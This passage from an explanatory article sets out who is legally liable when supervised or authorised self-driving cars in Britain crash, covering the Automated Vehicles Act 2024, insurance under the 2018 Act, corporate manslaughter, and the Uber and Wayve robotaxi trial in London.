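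Two accidents cannot show how often workers fail to stop, because nobody investigates the many jobs that end without harm. The aviation figure is more useful because flight recorders capture every unstable approach, including those that end well. Self-driving cars record enough data for a similar measure. A company could find the moments when a car came close to another road user without slowing, and calculate how often its drivers intervened. If that rate fell after managers criticised early takeovers, a reviewer would have good evidence that the drivers had little authority in practice.

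### Who answers in law for a missed intervention

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility on the person in the car or on the company behind it, depending on what the vehicle requires of the person. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive safely without someone monitoring it in order to intervene. A company must take responsibility for how the authorised vehicle drives. If the vehicle has a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over when the car signals, that person generally cannot be guilty of an offence because of how the car drove itself.

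The immunity ends if the car issues a request to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. Before that request, the user has no duty to watch for danger, so noticing a hazard earns them no credit under the act, and the company cannot blame them if they miss it. The act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured.

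Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans the full set of regulations for late 2027, according to *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial, according to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026). Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra*, citing an Italian newspaper, reports that the licences are for ordinary private-hire cars with drivers. The companies need separate approval to remove the driver, according to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*.

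| Arrangement in Britain | What the person in the car must do | Who answers for how the car drives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised trial, as in London now | Watch constantly and intervene | The safety driver, as with any other car, and possibly the companies |
| Authorised car with a user-in-charge | Take over when the car asks | The authorised company, until the handover |
| Authorised car without a user-in-charge | Nothing | The authorised company and a licensed operating company |

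Someone injured by one of the London cars might find it harder to claim compensation than someone injured by a fully self-driving car. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay when a car that was driving itself causes an accident, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was negligent. But the Act applies only when nobody has to control or monitor the car. Anthony Gold concludes that a safety driver's presence would appear to prevent it from applying, though the answer depends on the driver's duties and the car's operating mode. If the Act does not apply, the victim might have to prove that the driver missed a reasonable opportunity to intervene, that the software was defective, or both.

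Companies could also be criminally liable. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law, an organisation is guilty if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death and senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. A company that removed a second operator and ignored its own camera footage might be held criminally responsible for those decisions, although the standard is high.

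Judging a stop, or a failure to stop, would depend on detailed evidence of what the operator could see. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that an operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration for journalists two days before the launch. A Wayve manager said this was exactly why the company starts with safety operators. The takeover may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary, and it could have been reasonable either way. To judge it, a reviewer would need footage from the operator's position, a record of where the operator was looking, and the instructions the operator had received about when to intervene.
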